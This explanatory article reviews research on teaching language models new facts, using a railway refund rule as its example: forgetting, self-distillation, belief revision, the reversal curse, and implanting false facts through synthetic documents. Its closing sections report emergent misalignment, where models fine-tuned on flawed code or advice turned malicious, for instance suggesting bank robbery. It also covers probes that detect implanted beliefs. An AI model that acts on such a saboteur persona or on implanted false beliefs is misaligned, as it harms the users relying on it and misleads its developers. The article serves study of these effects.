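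*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for on-policy training but not the law relating forgetting to KL divergence. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. On the puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.5 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering the score on other tasks. Across the smaller models, however, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). The researchers estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

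They also tested how recently the model must have written the answers it trains on. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the questions was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, and this takes much less computation than writing new answers at every step. But in their simulations, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was very far from what the model already did.

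*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found two models whose answers had drifted equally far by another measure, though one had kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-3B and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the groups of components behind old skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly. This evidence suggests that divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign but does not replace testing the model on old questions.

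A more serious objection is that the comparison may have been unfair to supervised fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes little forgetting with lower learning rates and smaller batches, and achieves similar gains on the new task. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a batch is the set of examples used for that step.) Chen and colleagues had found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same gains, even with more training. This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor* than to most studies because it compared the methods across many settings.

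In one case reported by Cho and colleagues, the lowest learning rate was best both for learning a new task and for keeping old knowledge. At a rate of 0.0000001, Qwen3-1.7B gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97% of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At a rate 100 times higher, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and kept 33% of those answers. Results at the rates in between did not follow a smooth pattern, so the railway would have to try several rates on its own model. That would still take less work than adopting a new training method.

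*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to training examples in which the model confidently predicts one word and the example contains another. Ignoring the conflicting words during training nearly eliminated forgetting. This could help a developer who is teaching a skill, but the railway's new rule consists of such words. If the assistant confidently predicts "60" minutes, training would ignore the "30" that should replace it.

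### On-policy training without a score

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can score answers, and a set of documents about fares doesn't come with one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by using the model as its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, is given a question together with a worked answer or the relevant document. The other copy is given only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the second copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's at each word of that answer. In a test on using software tools, the teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

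They tested it on new facts by training Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. They asked the model direct questions, such as which regions an earthquake hit, and indirect questions that depended on the articles without referring to them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
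| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Putting the article in the prompt still worked best, though in practice a search might fetch the wrong one. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. Some trained models picked up their teacher's habit of starting with "Based on the text..." even when there was no text. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, a practice that *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* criticises.

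Padmanabhan and colleagues use a version that takes less compute because the model writes nothing during training. They split each document, show the teacher the earlier sentences, and train the student, which doesn't see those sentences, to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence. On one set of documents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by nearly 15 points on following instructions and more than 25 on maths. Their method kept both drops below 5 points and taught the model the new material better. So a model can avoid much of the forgetting without training on its own answers.

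Ordinary fine-tuning mainly damaged *post-training* skills, such as following instructions and reasoning, which developers teach a model after pre-training. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it declined, with a correlation of about 0.9. Refusals and politeness also come from post-training, so the railway should test them, although Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't.

Training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its score on a hard maths test rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the maths stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score started at 48.9% and finished at 9.9%. A model trained with reinforcement learning gained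 less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues think the trouble comes from correcting the student word by word, which also teaches it the teacher's quirks. Scoring only the whole answer gives the student little information about phrasing. If the teacher is then updated from the student, the quirks feed back into the next round of corrections. In one version with a fast-changing teacher, scores fell to near zero. Updating the teacher only every ten steps repaired much of the damage in their maths experiments.

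### Twenty facts in a row

A real assistant will need more than one update. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, training a new adapter for each one and merging it into the weights before starting on the next. One fact concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts. Some questions required the model to state a fact and others to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

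In one version of the experiment, the training repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. In another, it used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. Three further versions used distillation, with a teacher that had the fact in its prompt:

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
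| On-policy distillation (two forms) | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples, supervised | 46% |

With a second set of facts, repeated statements scored 2.9% and varied examples 36.8%.

One might guess that varied examples work by storing each fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact in either style, followed by ten later facts in either style, and then asked about the first:

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
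|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used to teach the later facts made a difference of nearly 38 points, while the method used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. A railway's assistant could therefore lose a refund rule it was carefully taught in June if someone taught it a new station name in September by repeating one sentence.

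Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, and the researchers didn't control for this. If larger changes cause more forgetting, varied examples may help simply by keeping the changes small, which would fit the general idea behind *RL's Razor*.

These results weaken the case for on-policy methods but don't overturn it. On-policy distillation kept about twice as much as distillation on the teacher's answers, as its supporters would predict, but both forms of distillation did worse than plain supervised training on good examples. A weak teacher probably doesn't fully explain this, because the original model scored 91% under lenient marking when it had the fact in its prompt. However, the teacher here was the current model, which earlier updates had already damaged. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* also used a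 larger model and trained on all its new facts together. For a small model that learns one fact at a time, the choice of examples seems to matter more than whether the model writes them.

Using O-LoRA to keep the adapters apart didn't help much. It cut the overlap between them from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but accuracy on questions that required using an earlier fact was only 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without it. The overlap was already tiny without O-LoRA, so something else probably made the facts interfere.

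Many of the lost facts left traces in the model. Teaching a fact raises the probability that the model gives to a sentence stating it. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about an earlier fact after repeated-statement training, O'Neill and colleagues found that a median of 69% of that increase remained. More than two thirds of the model's wrong answers to such questions contained content from a fact it had learned later. The traces resemble the unused knowledge that Zheng and colleagues restored with brief retraining, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't try to restore the lost facts.

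Even with the best method, which taught each fact through varied examples, accuracy on a general test of maths, knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. However, none of the methods replayed earlier facts. The varied examples for all twenty facts total only 480, so anyone updating a real system could keep them and mix them into every later round.

### Yearly updates and long runs of edits

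*Continued pre-training* on recent text can teach a model about a whole year's events. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried it on six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, using educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended and covering about 16 months for most of the models. Five of the six got better at questions about recent news, and five got better at questions about older news. Average scores on 13 general benchmarks moved by no more than a point.

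Old pages in the new data probably explain much of this. In each new collection, 60–70% of the page addresses had already appeared in an earlier one, so the new data included a lot of accidental replay. A railway that trained only on its new fare documents would not get this benefit.

Again, many individual answers changed in ways the averages didn't show. Depending on the model, between 8.5% and 13.1% of true-or-false questions about older news went from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, 8.5% went from right to wrong and 8.2% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, which are common in true-or-false tests, but a developer who had predicted individual answers would still have been wrong about many of them.

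A carefully filtered collection of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader one of 40 billion, and adapters with enough capacity matched full training. The best learning rates for new knowledge and for general ability differed by about a factor of ten. Llama models mostly gained less than the others. Across the six models, those already trained on more text per weight tended to gain less, which fits Marek and colleagues' finding that heavily trained models have little room left. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which gained little despite a fairly low ratio of text to weights.

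These models had not yet learned to act as assistants, and the general benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and common sense, which Padmanabhan and colleagues found to be the most durable skills. Öncel and colleagues then taught two of the models to follow instructions, and the new knowledge survived. Further training on people's preferences eroded some of that knowledge in one model and improved it in the other. A railway with a finished assistant usually can't repeat these stages every year, as a laboratory can. The study also covered only one update per model, so it doesn't show what happens after five.

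Direct edits cause interference too. The smallest change that gives the two-weight network its new answer moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5), so an editing program that looks for small changes needs an extra rule to protect the old answer. The changes also add up over many edits. After 1,000 edits of one unit each, the weights end up about 32 units from where they started if the edits' directions are unrelated, and 1,000 units away if the edits all push the same way.

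Some evidence suggests that different edits depend on the same weights. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study of two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. Switching off less than 10% of the edited weights undid more than 70% of the edits that the researchers had not used to choose those weights. Methods designed for many successive edits limit the size of each change, keep the edits in a separate store beside frozen weights, or write them into a copy of one layer. The last two approaches mostly avoid changing the original weights, so they resemble the external stores that the railway was already considering.

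### Matching the method to the update

For a single rule, the prompt or a document store is still better. If it has to go into the weights, the staff should write varied examples, mix in the examples from every earlier update, and train once on all of that month's changes. If a device relies on direct edits, the staff should restore its original weights each time and apply all the current edits together, so that new edits aren't made to already edited weights.

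The new fare system is a better candidate for training. The staff could first try supervised fine-tuning at several low learning rates, mixing varied questions about fares with replay examples written by the old assistant on as many other subjects as possible. If the assistant still loses too much old knowledge, self-distillation is worth the extra compute, provided the assistant answers fare questions well when the fare documents are in its prompt. A small model might not, and would then be a poor teacher.

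Reinforcement learning suits skills that a program can check, such as filling in the refund form correctly. It is less suited to new facts, because it can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives. If the assistant never says "30 minutes", there is no correct answer to reward.

EWC is most useful when the railway can't keep old examples, for instance because it has to delete passengers' conversations. The railway would need to calculate the Fisher numbers before deleting the examples, and to avoid the shortcut that ignores well-learned answers. Continued pre-training makes sense mainly for an organisation that can redo the post-training afterwards. With any of these methods, the staff should set aside some old questions that aren't used in the training or the replay, and measure both the divergence and the number of wrong answers on them.

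## Making a new fact agree with what follows from it

Protecting a system's old knowledge doesn't ensure that it will apply what follows from a new fact. The railway's assistant might correctly state that refunds begin at a 30-minute delay and then refuse one to a passenger whose train arrived 40 minutes late.

### What logic asks for

Philosophers call the general problem *belief revision*: when someone learns a new fact, how should their other beliefs change? The classic theory is by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents a believer as a set of sentences, *K*, which includes everything that follows from them. Learning a new sentence φ turns *K* into a revised set, *K* ∗ φ. The central requirements are:

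| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The believer accepts the new sentence | $\varphi \in K \ast \varphi$ |
| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict each other, unless φ contradicts itself | if $\varphi \nvdash \bot$, then $K \ast \varphi \nvdash \bot$ |
| Minimal change | If φ contradicts nothing in *K*, the believer adds it and gives up nothing | if $\neg\varphi \notin K$, then $K \ast \varphi = Cn(K \cup \{\varphi\})$ |

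Here ⊥ is a contradiction, ⊬ means "does not imply", and *Cn* adds everything that follows from a set of sentences.

The difficulty comes when the new sentence does contradict old beliefs. The believer should then give up as little as possible, but there may be several ways to do that. Suppose the assistant holds three beliefs:

- Refunds begin at 60 minutes' delay.
- Meal vouchers begin at the same delay as refunds.
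- Meal vouchers begin at 60 minutes' delay.

The assistant then learns that refunds begin at 30 minutes. It must drop the old refund rule, and its two beliefs about vouchers now conflict. It can keep the belief that vouchers follow refunds and conclude that they begin at 30 minutes, or keep the belief that they begin at 60 minutes and conclude that they no longer follow refunds. Either way it accepts the new rule, avoids contradiction and keeps one of its three beliefs, so logic gives no reason to prefer either option. AGM uses a ranking of beliefs to make the choice, but the ranking has to come from outside the theory. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that philosophers have proposed many standards for this choice but have not agreed on one.

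AGM also treats belief as all or nothing. The main alternative gives each belief a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule. Let *L* be the claim that the company ties vouchers to refunds, and *N* a notice that announces the new refund rule without mentioning vouchers:

$$P(L \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(N \mid L)\,P(L) + P(N \mid \neg L)\,P(\neg L)}$$

Suppose a company that ties the two together would leave vouchers out of its notice 20% of the time, and any other company would leave them out 80% of the time. A reader who was 90% sure of the tie before seeing the notice should now be 69% sure, and should think vouchers probably begin at 30 minutes. A reader who started at 50% should drop to 20%, and should think they probably don't. Readers can therefore use probabilities to reach a conclusion that they couldn't reach by logic alone, but the conclusion depends on what they believed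 beforehand.

### What a single sentence leaves open

People who edit language models mostly want the model to accept the new fact and stay consistent, as AGM requires. Hase and colleagues object that the usual edit contains too little information to determine what would count as consistent. A typical edit is a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". It gives no source or explanation, so nobody can tell whether it means that the tower moved or that it was never in Seattle.

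Another of their examples is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so a tester who asks the edited model for Obama's nationality has no single right answer to check for. Denials cause a similar problem. If the edit is that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the tester can't know which new address the model should give.

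The right response also depends on the model's earlier beliefs, as it did for the two readers of the notice. Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that had checked those beliefs. They also question whether a model has a single set of beliefs, because it learned from text by many authors and might reproduce different authors' beliefs in different contexts.

Researchers have several ways to avoid the objection. Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers should look to alternatives to editing, such as updating the documents a model consults. Hase and colleagues disagree, because they think people need to control individual beliefs in the model itself. Cohen and colleagues, who wrote the tests about Prince's siblings, included only consequences that follow for certain, not those that are merely likely. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single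 sentence with several paragraphs about a world in which it is true. If the sentence says that gravity weakens faster with distance than it really does, for example, the longer description can specify whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same.

The railway can use the same approach more easily than a researcher can, because its managers don't have to estimate the probability that vouchers now begin at 30 minutes. They can set the rule themselves and write it down.

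Even when the right answer is clear, edits often fail to reach it. Hase and colleagues created an artificial world of 100,000 facts, in which some facts made others likely. For example, where people had studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on text about this world. A separate statistical program counted the same sentences and worked out what a rational believer should conclude after each edit:

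$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose that, after an edit, a model assigns a 95% probability to someone having studied at a school where 70% of students became architects, and a 5% probability to a school where 10% did. The model should then assign a probability of 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 67%, to that person being an architect.

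The edited model always gave the new fact correctly, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed a second answer about the same person, such as their occupation, accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%. In one case the model learned where a woman had studied but did not treat a statement of that fact as true. A model this small can do almost no logical reasoning, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better.

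### Consequences and reversals since 2023

Cohen and colleagues called the further changes that an edit should bring *ripple effects*, and in 2023 editing methods often failed to produce them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports that even when models get immediate consequences right, their accuracy still drops sharply as the number of reasoning steps grows. It describes earlier remedies as specialised, since each repairs one kind of failure. This matters to the railway because real claims involve several steps. A passenger whose first train was 10 minutes late may miss a connection, arrive 35 minutes late and ask only whether the first delay counts.

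In the simplest failure, a model misses something that follows from a new fact in a single step. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model answered questions such as who composed the piece with the right name 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it did so 0% of the time, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty rewordings of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the same order.

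GPT-4 showed a similar gap in real knowledge. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Privacy training may have led it to withhold some answers, though Llama models without such training also showed a gap. When the statement was in the prompt, models could easily reverse it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure with a very simple network. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens a link from Alice to Bob. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" needs a link from Bob to Alice, which training leaves no stronger than Bob's links to the other wives. They found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" helps. These contain no new information, but the simplest set of weights that fits both kinds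 of sentence also contains the right reverse links. In a model with a billion weights, adding these sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%.

Other remedies hide words during training and make the model fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained the ordinary way scored near 0% on reversed questions. When training hid words, Gemma-3 4B scored 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name the model later had to supply.

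They also looked inside the models that had improved and found that the internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the fact twice, once for each direction. If so, an update could correct one copy and leave the other out of date. Elhelo and colleagues warned of a similar problem with different question formats.

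The practical advice has changed little since 2024, when Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, says the remedies it covers all aim to show models both forms of a fact. So the railway's training material should include "Refunds begin at 30 minutes" and "After 30 minutes, a passenger can claim a refund". But some reversals are invalid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. Every passenger who arrived 40 minutes late can claim a refund, but not every passenger with a refund arrived 40 minutes late.

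### Teaching a model 24 false facts

*Believe It or Not* asks how far a model will carry a new fact into other tasks, and whether it will keep to that fact under pressure. Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time. They used 24 facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |
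| Events before it ends | 5 | Golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The railway's refund rule is most like the second group. Nothing about 30 minutes is implausible, but the model's training data says otherwise.

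The researchers compared three ways to teach each fact, including *prompting* and *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and the researchers kept the most effective one. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on thousands of generated documents that all treated the fact as true.

The other method, *AlphaEdit*, changes selected weights directly. It treats a layer of the network as a lookup table that turns a *key*, the internal activity for a subject, into a *value*, the activity that leads to an answer. To change the capital of France from Paris to Rome, it finds a layer that seems to hold the fact and records the key for France, *k*, and the value for Rome, *v*. It then looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights *W* such that

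$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

where *K*₀ contains keys collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the layer's response to those keys the same, just as projection protected the old input of the two-weight network.

The researchers tested whether the model used a fact by giving it practical tasks, asking about consequences and requesting rough estimates. For example, after teaching it that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents usually applied the new fact, though less reliably when it was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply it.

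The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method replaces one short answer with another, while these facts came with paragraphs of supporting detail. The researchers had to break them into single-sentence edits. If an edit included too little context, the model couldn't connect it to the others. If it included too much, the key represented the surrounding words as well as the subject. Rewording each edit many times didn't consistently help. A fairer test would use a fact with a short answer, such as a station's new name.

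The researchers tested whether models would keep a false fact under pressure. They told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in text that stated the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. More reasoning made no consistent difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake claim, noted that 350 °F was common advice and still chose 450 °F.

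Evidence in the context reduced the model's belief in the false fact much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. But a false account swayed the original model about as much, so the drop mostly came from models' usual tendency to follow supplied text. A railway that trains the new rule into the weights therefore still needs to remove the old rule from its document store.

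The researchers also used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. An ordinary probe classed most of the false facts as true after either prompting or document training, except the egregious ones. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, caught most of them but missed all five facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The stricter probe may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents, which used words like "surprising" unusually often, so the model may still have treated the facts it caught as true.

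In another internal test, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in Qwen3-8B's middle layers while it produced an answer. In models trained on synthetic documents, these words appeared for other false facts but not for the one in those documents.

These results are encouraging for document training, but *Believe It or Not* used a language model to judge whether each response agreed with the true or the false version, and left ambiguous responses out of the score. A model that hedged half the time could still have scored 100%. The railway should count a hedge as a wrong answer, because a passenger with a valid claim needs to be told yes.

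### How researchers make synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues started with their description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model used it to propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for individual documents, then wrote them. Each document was then criticised and revised. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, and cost about $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document to make the trained model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

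One experiment measured the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document reworded the original description. The model trained on those documents did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required using the fact. A developer who tested only direct questions would have concluded that rewording was good enough. Variety probably helps because it makes the model connect the fact with many subjects during training.

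Clear statements and agreement with the original description mattered too. Realism mattered much less, and replacing unknown experts with famous ones made no difference. Even labelling a document as false weakened belief only in egregious facts. If a railway's training files include old policies marked "withdrawn", the model may therefore learn those policies despite the label. It is safer to delete them or rewrite them to state the current rule.

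Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, with plausible facts needing fewer than very implausible ones. The railway could start with a few thousand and add more only if the model did badly on tests of the fact's consequences.

### Two laws of gravity in one model

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's law, but would cut it to an eighth under the false inverse-cube law. After document training, Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

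It is hard to say which law this model believes. Hase and colleagues' suggestion about many authors might explain this, since a physics student and a critical reviewer write different kinds of text. The model might also reach the answer by separate routes for different kinds of question, as Elhelo and colleagues found for ordinary facts. *Believe It or Not* doesn't test either explanation.

A model whose use of the false law depends on the task can still be quite predictable if the developer forecasts each task separately. Suppose the model uses the law in 95% of physics problems but accepts it in only 10% of criticisms (these figures are invented). A developer whose test contains nine problems for every criticism will measure 86.5% and may forecast that figure for both tasks. If users ask for problems and criticisms equally often, that forecast's expected Brier score is 0.36, worse than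 the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Separate forecasts of 95% and 10% would score 0.07.

The same split could cause errors within a single conversation. Some assistants draft an answer and then check it for mistakes. If the railway's assistant correctly wrote "30 minutes" in the draft but treated it as an error during the check, the passenger would see "60 minutes". Testing only the drafts would not reveal this. The risk is probably smaller for a refund rule than for a law of physics, since models trained on plausible false facts usually failed to identify them as false when asked to criticise them. But the staff can easily add a few checking tasks to their tests to make sure.

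### Working through the consequences

The railway's staff already have test cases for some consequences of the new rule, but they need a fuller list. They can search their policies for every mention of refunds, delays or 60 minutes, and then work through real claims. Beside each consequence they write whether it should change and what settles the matter:

| Consequence | Should it change? | What settles it |
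|---|---|---|
| A passenger 40 minutes late gets no refund | Yes | The new rule |
| A passenger 20 minutes late gets no refund | No | The new rule |
| A passenger who misses a connection and arrives 35 minutes late gets no refund | Yes, if the company counts delay at the final station | The definition of delay |
| Meal vouchers begin at 60 minutes | Undecided | A manager |

Editing a single sentence leaves questions like the one in the last row unanswered. If a manager decides that vouchers will stay at 60 minutes, the staff should write down the decision and the reason for it. If nobody has decided yet, the assistant should pass such questions to a person. The completed list then serves the same purpose as Slocum and colleagues' longer description.

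For a single refund rule, the staff can put that list in the context. They should write out consequences that take several steps, because models are least likely to work those out for themselves. If they are training a new fare system into the weights, they can use the list to generate station notices, replies to complaints, worked claims and staff guidance, and include valid reversals. Another reason for this variety is that varied examples did less damage to facts learned earlier in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. Some documents should cover what stays the same, such as the 20-minute delay.

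The staff also need to keep some consequences out of the training material, and these should be whole kinds of case rather than rewordings of cases the model has seen. Suppose they write training documents about 60 of their 100 consequence cases and hold back the 40 that involve season tickets. If the assistant then gets 57 of the 60 right but only 22 of the 40, its overall score is 79%, but it scores 95% on the cases it was trained on and 55% on those held back. The 55% is the better estimate of how it will handle consequences missing from the list. The staff can add season tickets to the next round of training, but they will then need to hold back another kind of case.

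The staff should test each important consequence in more than one way. The assistant might have to answer a question about it, reverse it, use it to fill in a claim form, check a letter that mentions it and keep to it when a passenger argues. The staff should report the score for each test separately and avoid training the assistant specifically to pass the tests. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a fact without naming the prompt as its source, its scores rose, but they concluded that the scores had become harder to trust as evidence of belief.

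## Behaviour that changes outside the subject of the training

After training on the new fares, the railway's assistant might pass every test on fares and their consequences, keep all its old knowledge, and still treat passengers differently. It might have become curt, or too ready to tell people what they want to hear. The staff would have little reason to expect this, because the fare documents don't mention how to treat passengers. Since 2025 researchers have found many side effects of this kind, some much more serious.

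### Insecure code and old bird names

Jan Betley and colleagues came across the best-known case by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A system is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want.

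Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave the copies 44 test prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

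Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o began with freelance work. A copy trained on bad advice about cars began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, which is awkward because a reviewer is less likely to notice them. (Part of the difference may come from the marking, which set aside answers that read as satire.)

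The size of the effect varies a lot. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained four open models of 27 to 32 billion weights on insecure code and gave them prompts from a public chatbot site. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil), and the average was 27.7. When they instead trained one of the four on bad medical advice and asked it Betley's original eight questions, only 4.5% of its answers were misaligned.

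A railway that trains a model on correct fares is unlikely to see anything this extreme. In the OpenAI experiments, mixing correct answers into the bad ones could reduce the effect, and ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. After training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Such repairs may still be less reliable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples reversed the damage almost at once, but traced most of this reversal to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then undo the misalignment.

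Harmless training data can also have odd effects. In a later study, Betley and other colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889 (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Researchers call this *weird generalisation*. A reviewer checking the training answers one at a time would have found only bird names that people once used. Similarly, an assistant that a railway trained on the historic names of its stations might quote fares in shillings.

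### Three explanations

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain both cases by the *selection of a persona*. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. We can write this with Bayes' rule, where *c* is a character, *x* a request and *y* the answer in the training data:

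$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose a model starts by treating the assistant as 98% likely to be a careful programmer and 2% likely to be a saboteur. The careful programmer leaves a serious flaw in 1% of tasks and the saboteur in 50% (these figures are invented). One flawed answer in the training data raises the probability of the saboteur to 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. A saboteur might well want to harm people in other ways, so the model's behaviour also changes on subjects far from programming.

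If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a security class, both characters would have supplied it and the probability would have stayed at 2%. Consistent with this, when researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Changing the requests in this way is called *inoculation prompting*.

The OpenAI team also looked inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features that had become more active after the bad training. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the "toxic persona", is also active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned,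 and subtracting it from the badly trained copies suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same with four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Li and colleagues think all this makes the phenomenon sound stranger than it is. On their account it is *ordinary learning from data*, which affects questions more strongly the closer they are to the training examples. They measured closeness in the original model, before any harmful training:

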